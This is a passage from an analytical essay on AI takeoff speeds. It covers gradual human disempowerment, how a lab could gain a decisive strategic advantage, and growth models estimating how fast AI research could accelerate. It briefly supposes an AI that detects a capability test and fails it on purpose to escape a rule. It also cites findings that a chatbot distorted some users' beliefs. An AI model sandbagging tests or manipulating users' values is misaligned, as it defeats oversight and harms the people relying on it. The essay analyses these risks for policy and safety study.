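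Harm could also grow much faster than ability. A system that can carry out nine of the ten steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure may do little damage until it can carry out the tenth, when it may do a great deal. The calculation is more useful for showing how old the evidence behind a decision could be. An official might start drafting a rule after studying systems that handle one-hour tasks, and by the time the rule takes effect, systems might handle more than a week's work.

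### Whether people would use the time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an article for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give reasons to think that a slow takeoff would allow more and better work on AI safety. Researchers can't see far ahead at present because nobody knows quite what form AGI will take. During a slow takeoff, they would have a much better idea of what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society. Once people saw the problem as imminent, they might support safety work at least as widely as they support work on climate change, and the total amount of work might increase by a factor of hundreds. Researchers could also do more projects in sequence, each building on the last.

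People concerned with safety have argued against building an AGI modelled on the brain because it would be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal design. But its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself quickly, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that perhaps people should prefer it for the extra time this would leave to adapt. They still advise safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, because so much less work would get done in one that each extra piece would make more difference.

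Climate change is an awkward model for the hope that a slower AI transition will leave time to adapt. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that elegant policies such as carbon pricing have been hard to enact, and that cap-and-trade systems often have so many loopholes that they do little good. Progress has come from a messy combination of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. People did act on the warning about the climate, but their response has taken decades. The essay predicts that AI will also require regulatory agencies with large, skilled staffs, and a new agency might still be hiring three years into an AI takeoff.

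Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In 2021 he responded to Christiano's prediction that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff" was already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky asked whether people would be alarmed in the way they were about Covid. He said rich countries had mostly got what they needed, nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories, and the FDA was still working at its leisurely pace. Politicians did react, but the measures he thought an emergency obviously called for weren't even up for discussion. He added that he wasn't commenting on hard versus soft takeoff in particular.

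Covid is mixed evidence that extra time helps governments adapt. They wasted a lot of time, yet the United States authorised a vaccine within a year of the first reported cases, which it couldn't have done if the pandemic had run its course in a month. Covid is a good reason to doubt that governments would use extra time well, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would do better with it than without it.

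Governments have also slowed technologies down before. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* lists human gene editing, nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified crops in Europe and radiological "death dust" weapons. The public worried about these technologies, and coalitions pushed politicians or scientists to slow them, even though the fears weren't always about existential risks. The essay suggests that the same could happen with AI if a longer takeoff let it spread further through the economy first. But slowing a technology is easier than adapting to it, since a country that keeps out a crop doesn't have to adjust to its effects. Also, few of these technologies promised as large an advantage over rivals as powerful AI might.

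People might learn from early accidents what they don't learn from warnings. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* quotes the hope that AI systems will have smaller failures before any that could cause extinction, and that developers will learn from these instead of just patching the system and redeploying it. The survey says this won't necessarily happen. The incidents of 2026 have begun to test that hope.

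A slower takeoff would give people more time to reach an agreement, but more of them would have to agree. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, it would offer many opportunities to affect events, but nobody would control them, except possibly a few big actors such as the American and Chinese governments. In a fast takeoff, whoever had the first AI to take off could act without lobbying anyone.

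### Whether a hard takeoff could disrupt people less

In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), Gopal Sarma rejects the idea that a faster takeoff must bring more upheaval. He thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" misleads people into picturing a nuclear chain reaction that tears through society. Takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence rises, and the world around people need not change at the same rate. A more intelligent system would also act with more information, insight and skill. Sarma concludes that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if the AI's designers had given it the right values and made its goals stable.

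Sarma is right to separate how fast AI advances from how fast it changes society. A superintelligence that emerged suddenly could at first leave every job, school and court as it was, then introduce changes over fifty years and check how people responded to each one. Sarma doesn't describe a schedule like this, but it fits his picture of change carried out thoughtfully. A soft takeoff could easily be more disruptive, with twenty years of only partly reliable systems making mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid.

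Sarma acknowledges that his argument assumes correctly designed systems, but he makes this assumption for both hard and soft takeoffs, even though speed affects how likely it is to hold. Before a hard takeoff, developers would have to get the AI's values right without any practice on similar systems. During a soft one, if Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right, many more people would be working on the problem and would understand it better. Suppose, for illustration, that developers would succeed in one in ten hard takeoffs and half of soft ones. If failure meant extinction, it would make sense to prefer a soft takeoff even if it brought decades of avoidable disruption.

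Alignment as Sarma describes it also requires some time for people to think. He adopts three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, under which a machine aims only to realise human values, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them by observing people's choices. A superintelligence could learn a lot from books and video in an afternoon. But people haven't yet made choices about questions such as whether a copied mind may vote, and they would need time to form an opinion worth learning from.

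Sarma accepts that alignment wouldn't make everybody agree. If two people each want an apple and there is only one, conflict may be inevitable. The pace of change sometimes creates the same problem. Some people would want the new world immediately, perhaps because they were dying, while others would want to live out their lives in the old one. An AI could often satisfy both groups, but not where they had to live under the same laws.

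An AI that set the timetable would therefore be making political decisions, without a mandate unless people had given it one before the takeoff. People would also depend on the AI to keep giving them time, as with Goertzel's AI nanny. In a soft takeoff, they would have that time because the technology advanced slowly.

### Shortening the response time

Governments could also try to respond faster. If an AI ability doubles every four months, cutting the response time from 39 months to three would reduce its growth before they act from about 860-fold to about 1.7-fold. Legislatures rarely pass a complicated statute in three months, but they can pass one in advance that states what must happen when AI reaches a specified level.

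MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work now on laws for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space, and on institutions that would prevent an extreme concentration of power. They argue that some measures are feasible only in advance, such as an agreement to share power after AGI, because whoever was ahead by then would have little reason to sign.

An advance rule can also change who bears the burden when a regulator is slow. If companies may deploy a system until the regulator objects, the public is exposed to the risk while the regulator decides, whereas if companies must wait for approval, they lose sales instead. Requiring approval before deployment does much less about a system that a laboratory uses only internally, to build the next one.

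Rules written in advance rely on guesses. Bostrom expects early preparations to become obsolete during a slow takeoff, but people would have time to replace them. In a hard takeoff, they would be stuck with the rules they already had, including the mistakes. For example, a rule that takes effect when an AI passes a certain test is useless if the AI can tell that it is being tested and fails on purpose.

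MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to use AI themselves and to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced systems. They propose building and testing tools for advice, negotiation and collective decisions now, so that these are widely used by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. They think that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still hold back good decision-making.

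According to Sienicki and Sienicki, human reviewers have real control only if they have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the ability to change what happens. AI could greatly improve the evidence and save reviewers some time. But if a minister has one hour to approve a thousand decisions from a two-page summary, the approval is a formality, and the government has responded faster mostly by leaving the minister out of the decision.

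Neither approach does much to help values and habits adapt. A parliament can decide in 2027 what a court should do in 2032, but not what people will approve of by then, and people can't get used to something that doesn't exist yet. A society might want to live with AI judges for five years before deciding whether to keep them, and neither approach can shorten that time.

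## How a gradual transition could still leave people behind

The case for a slower takeoff assumes that people keep enough power to use the extra time. But they might gradually hand that power to AI, in steps that each seem sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if AI never makes a sudden leap in ability and no AI tries to seize power.

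The paper starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also need people to do the work, and the paper suggests that this need may protect people more than their votes do. A dictator who starves the population also loses taxpayers and soldiers. No society has ever run without human labour and thought, so it is easy to overlook how much people's welfare depends on being needed.

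### What happens when AI does the work

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people would lose the income that gives businesses a reason to serve them.

A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose customers to faster rivals. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions when they hire people, but face few comparable costs when they use AI. Once a job looked likely to disappear, fewer people would train for it, so employers would need AI even more.

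In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer while AI systems make more of the economy's decisions and control more of its resources. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. The early signs might be reassuring in both versions. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that judged the transition by wages would therefore notice the problem late.

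Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Until now, these have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of a society's culture, a belief could spread without doing people any good. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1, a model from another company, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

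AI could also speed up cultural change. Over the past few decades, people have slowly become warier of spam, online radicalisation and social media algorithms. If AI can try out thousands of conspiracy theories and keep the most compelling, people will have less time to learn to resist each one. Culture could therefore change too fast for people to adapt, even if AI's abilities grew slowly.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper attributes much of the growth of public education and political rights to this need. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to invest in their citizens. Automated soldiers might not refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance could help the police stop a protest before it started. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws.

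The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, urges governments to introduce the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens better fit the milder kind of disempowerment, since they share in the country's wealth but can't vote out its rulers. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it stayed one after oil made it rich. This suggests that institutions built while a state needs its citizens can survive after it stops needing them, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

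### How one loss leads to another

People who lost their economic power might hope to use the state to get it back. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, it would prevent poverty but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. A government that protected people from manipulative AI culture would need the power to decide what they may see. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because each remedy relies more heavily on an institution that AI is also weakening.

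Influence also works as well against people's interests as for them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this spiral, because people govern the economy and the state using values they form through culture. It says social media algorithms have already shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only a 2014 book chapter, which is weak support for so large a claim. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why governments might waste the time a slow takeoff gives them. In its scenario, they rush to help industries that visibly collapse and neglect the slow erosion of people's economic role. After thirty years, elections still take place, but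 representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. The paper doesn't show that this will happen, though an official facing a crisis every month could easily behave that way.

### Who would actually lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that culture could become more dangerous once people are no longer productive, but doubts that everybody would lose power. If AI replaced every worker, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments could heavily tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still choose which culture to pay for. If developers had solved alignment, heads of state and company bosses would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control.

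The essay therefore expects that either a small group will end up with most of the power or AI systems will turn out to be misaligned. Its guess is that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely. This is a serious objection to the idea that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is much less reassuring to a nurse who owns no shares. If all income went to a few thousand shareholders, most people would be left behind even though humans still owned everything.

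The essay's argument about culture is weaker, because culture shapes what people want to buy. The argument depends on people noticing who is flourishing and copying them, but the same AI-made culture may shape what people think flourishing is.

Leaders can keep formal authority after losing real power, as British ministers still govern in the king's name. But English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought Charles I and had him executed, and more such conflicts followed.

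Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would fight over AI too. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse, and assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a resistance movement of people it has displaced. The United States, the European Union and China would also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws. "Social singularity" is his term for an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI, possibly before it exists.

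Resistance makes people less likely to lose power smoothly and uniformly, but it could still fail. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. A country that fought a civil war over AI would also have failed to adapt to it.

### How a six-month lead could become decisive

Most people could also fall behind if one company or government pulled far ahead. In 2019 Christiano was saying that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumed this was right but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world if it chose to.

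Kokotajlo reasoned that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. He asks readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as thirty years were then. A company might keep such a lead because its secrets wouldn't leak 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian, and his examples mostly concern ships and aircraft, which can defeat a country but not govern it.

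Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B when progress becomes 60 times as fast. If both rely entirely on their own secret discoveries, B follows the same path six months behind. But A's lead now equals thirty years of progress at the old speed, which is enough by Kokotajlo's standard.

He later concluded that his argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares the two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90% of the acceleration came from a wind blowing on both cars, the gap in time would shrink greatly. Published research is like the wind because it helps both projects.

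In his simple model, a project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If both companies get a share *s* of their progress from their own secret discoveries, A's lead grows from half a year of ordinary progress to ½ × 60^*s* years.

| Share of progress from secret discoveries | A's lead in ordinary progress | Time B needs to catch up with where A is now |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 years | 6 months |
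| Half | 3.9 years | 24 days |
| A tenth | 9 months | 5 days |
| None | 6 months | 3 days |

The result depends on B making secret discoveries of its own. Suppose instead that A does 30% of all research, publishes none of it, and nobody else rediscovers it. If the takeoff produces 100 years' worth of ordinary progress, B would get only 70 years' worth and end up 30 years behind A. This fits Kokotajlo's guess in the review that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

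A dominant laboratory that stops publishing is therefore more worrying than a close race between laboratories that share most of their work. Kokotajlo has since co-written "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed on Lawfare's podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to avoid a race, which would also make it harder for either to build up a lead unnoticed.

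### Slow progress up to a threshold

AI could advance slowly for twenty years and then very quickly. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki note on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, suggests that their views may be compatible. The world could become steadily stranger for years, as Christiano expects, and still face the rapid final stage that Yudkowsky expects.

Steady automation could produce this pattern. Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks, and AI does its share almost instantly while people do theirs at the usual speed. When AI can do 50 tasks, the project takes half as long. At 90 tasks it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 a hundred times. When AI can do the last one, human speed no longer limits the project. Computing power and experiments might still limit it, and people could speed up the remaining tasks by concentrating on them, so the real curve would be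 less extreme. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews a forecast with a similar final stage, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

During the slow period, people could come to rely on safeguards that only work for weaker AI. A hospital might learn over ten years that doctors catch most of its AI's mistakes, and make their approval its main safeguard. If the AI then became much better than the doctors within a year, they might no longer understand its reasoning well enough to find its remaining mistakes. If AI had already replaced many junior doctors, the hospital would also have fewer experienced doctors to turn to.

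Rivals might still restrain whoever crossed the threshold first. The wiki note attributes to Christiano the idea that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back somewhat effectively. They would have a much better chance if they were five days behind than six months behind.

### Telling adjustment from capture

If 20% of a country's people approved of AI judges in 2030 and 80% did in 2040, the polls alone wouldn't show whether opinion changed because the judges had proved fair or because AI systems had persuaded people. Culture influences all human values, so there are no uninfluenced values to compare the new ones with. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies.

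People's satisfaction is not a reliable guide either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these were more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study shows that people can like an exchange that weakens their own judgment, though it mostly measures the potential for harm and can't show that a society's values have changed.

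One test is whether people would have endorsed the change beforehand, given an accurate description of it. The 80% approval of AI judges in 2040 would look suspicious if the reasons for it would have horrified nearly everyone in 2030. But most men in 1800 would have rejected votes for women, so the test would condemn some of the best changes in history. It can also miss capture that happens in stages. People might accept AI judges for parking fines, then small claims, then custody cases, though they would have refused all three together at the start. By the time they consider custody cases, the earlier stages may have changed what they find acceptable.

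Another test is whether people can reverse the change. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. On that view, a country that could bring back human judges would not be permanently disempowered. But a legal right to bring them back would be of little use if nobody had trained as a judge for fifteen years. Even if there were plenty of trained judges, people whose values AI had captured might never want them back. The test can also misclassify healthy changes, because a literate society can't realistically return to illiteracy and has no reason to want to. People may also apply the test too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and calls for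 a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

Another possible test is whether people changed their minds for good reasons. Evidence that AI judges make fewer mistakes is a good reason to approve of them, unlike flattery from a chatbot. But people often come to accept things just by living with them. A child who grows up with AI judges may approve of them only because they are familiar, though most people approve of juries for the same reason. An AI could also mislead people with good arguments and true statements by leaving out everything on the other side. Persuasion experiments can measure how much people's opinions change, but not whether they change for good reasons.

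A change that fails all three tests should worry people much more than one that fails a single test. Comparing regions would also help. If Jedlička is right that regions will adopt AI at different speeds, people in a country without AI judges could examine the experience of neighbours that have them and form their own view. That comparison would be less useful if they used the same chatbots as their neighbours to make it.

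### Correction and competition

Optimists reply that people can correct gradual problems as they appear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, that understanding should improve along the way, and adds that people will have powerful AI to help them. On this view, people could leave most of the work on gradual problems until later and concentrate now on sudden takeovers, which might be impossible to stop by the time people noticed them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also reassured by how slowly new technologies spread.

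*Why They Disagree* used language models to reconstruct a similar argument from a podcast interview with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have throughout history. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive lead, and everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks persuasive attacks the way a filter blocks spam.

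The table above supports LeCun's point about leads, if laboratories do share their breakthroughs. His spam filter argument is less convincing. A spam filter works because people recognise spam and can correct the filter's mistakes, but if an assistant slowly changed people's values, they might see nothing to correct. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the risk came from the assistant itself.

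Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's autonomy, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. But they describe limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, because such limits sacrifice some of what AI could produce. If only some countries accept that loss, the strongest economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

Competition can prevent one project from gaining a decisive lead, but it also pushes every company and government to replace people with faster, cheaper AI. It would also give more people access to near-human AGI, including some who are selfish, which is the danger Goertzel fears most. An agreement to slow down would reduce the pressure, but whoever enforced it would need considerable power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that coordination might not be too hard, because few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another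 repeatedly. They would still have to agree on how to share the gains, and any that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't.

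## Models of how long a takeoff would last

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used "return on cognitive reinvestment" to mean how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. If the return is high enough, each round of improvement is faster than the last. If it is too low, progress slows even though AI is doing the work.

Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors at a fairly steady rate for millions of years, and he saw no sign that later gains in intelligence took much longer than earlier ones. This is some evidence that intelligence doesn't become steeply harder to increase up to the human level, but it is weaker evidence about higher levels, where there are no examples.

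Hanson preferred to extrapolate from the whole economy. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or a few months, though this estimate is based on only two past jumps. As in his debate with Yudkowsky, he expected many firms to share in the growth.

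Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the economist Michael Kremer found a feedback loop in the same long history. Over the past million years, population tended to grow faster when it was larger. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. Recent models of AI research have much the same structure, with chips running AI software in place of people.

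### The growth equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let *I* be all the research anyone has done on that software so far. The simplest model sets

*S* = *I*^*r*

so *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If *r* is 2, twice the research makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, it makes it only 1.4 times as good.

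While people do the research, their output determines how fast *I* grows. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good does twice as much research in the same time, so *I* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. To double *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. The software doing that research is also twice as good, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last.

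The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the example Yudkowsky gave in 1996, each doubling took half as long as the last. No finite *r* produces that pattern, because every doubling would have to take the same amount of research as the one before. Hanson in effect objected, in a 1998 email, that *r* must be much lower.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and that ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, separate AGI from superintelligence.

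| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | 100% | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 119% | 19 months | 98 months |

A takeoff of 13 months is on the border between hard and semi-hard, one of 25 months is semi-hard, and one of 98 months (over eight years) is soft. At *r* = 1.2, a law that took as long as the EU AI Act to go from proposal to entry into force would enter into force more than a year after the tenth doubling. At *r* = 0.8, legislators would have almost five years to see how the law worked before the tenth doubling.

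Nobody knows how many doublings a takeoff would need. If it needed twenty instead of ten, the total time would rise only from 13 to 14 months at *r* = 2, but from eight years to 55 at *r* = 0.8. It isn't clear that doublings of this kind lead to superintelligence, since having a thousand times as many researchers of human ability doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Ord calls such growth a labour explosion. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

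The example also holds the number of chips fixed. Worldwide AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months. If the chips used for AI research kept growing at that rate, the ten doublings at *r* = 0.8 would take about 24 months instead of 98, and those at *r* = 2 would take eight or nine. A low *r* therefore leads to a soft takeoff only if the chip supply also grows more slowly. That could happen, since chips need factories and electricity, and governments have far more control over the building of data centres, through planning permission, than over how hard new ideas are to find.

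### From Davidson's model to estimates of r

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents the best-known early model. It tracks effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His median estimate for crossing that gap was three years, which implies that effective compute doubles every 2.7 months on average. Spending, chips and algorithms all contribute to this growth. The 10,000-fold gap was a judgment, so the three-year estimate can't be much more certain than the gap itself.

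Later work mostly asks whether software could keep accelerating by itself once AI had fully automated AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *r* by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, used a model from the same family in 2025. So did Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*

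Tadepalli (2026) collects these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. He also includes two from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and one from computer chess (Erdil et al., 2024). The last column below applies each central estimate to the four-month example.

| Estimate | Evidence | *r* | Range | Ten doublings |
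|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 | 10–40 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 25 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 33 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 82 months |

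Most central estimates suggest a semi-hard takeoff, but the ranges are too wide to give much confidence in that. In the same example, Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision alone is 13 months to 14 years.

Tadepalli estimates *r* from two annual rates of change. The computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an *r* of 1.07. If efficiency had improved only twofold a year, *r* would be about 0.8, and the example would take about eight years instead of under three.

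The published estimates of *r* may be too high. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computing power grew quickly over the same years as research effort, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they don't. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors who publish in a field, which could bias the result either way.

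Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

Their equation splits *r* into *λ*/*β*, where *λ* describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. They use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. A *λ* above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that *λ* is below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would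 take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still a semi-hard takeoff at most, but the extra six months could matter to a government that has to pass a budget.

### Many researchers or better ones

All the estimates in the table treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is absurd, running more copies of a mediocre AI can't always replace a better one.

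His own model therefore separates efficiency (how much research a chip can do on tasks AI already handles) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but the research is held up until people do the rest. When capability improves alone, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. He shows that self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and that extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other.

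Each condition holds if its return is above 1. He estimated a return of 1.07 for efficiency, as in the table, and 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate is based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete and how task lengths are distributed. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Software accelerated by itself in 49% of them, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%.

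He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations do show that the rate of efficiency progress would be the most useful thing to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Laboratories could presumably measure this rate in their own systems, so much of the public uncertainty about takeoff speed may be avoidable.

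### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

These models mostly concern a future in which AI does nearly all AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop of AI improving AI could already sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. Across past models, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has added about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1. So for progress to keep up its pace without outside help, each gain of 4.5 points has to double the amount of research, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

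Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is roughly 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very probably exaggerating. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

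This seems a reasonable reading of the data, but the answer could easily change. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is over the threshold. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not the model that supplied the 16 points. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one estimate the paper cites is tenfold. That would lower the threshold to about 7% and put even the 9% above it, unless research effort has also grown faster than the calculation assumes. It may well have, because OpenAI and others now devote far more computing power to AI that writes their code.

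Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the process than others, so crossing the threshold could cause a growth spurt that soon stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing use to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and AI couldn't reduce it further.

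AI might also get very good at AI research without improving much at anything else. Programs and proofs are easy to check, so AI can practise on them millions of times, but it takes much longer to check whether a new welfare policy works. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow, checkable skills than in all skills at once. Most institutions would then have longer to adapt than the laboratories' own figures suggest, though the people who defend computer networks would not.

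### Computing power and experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run AI equivalent to 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which also takes computing power. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

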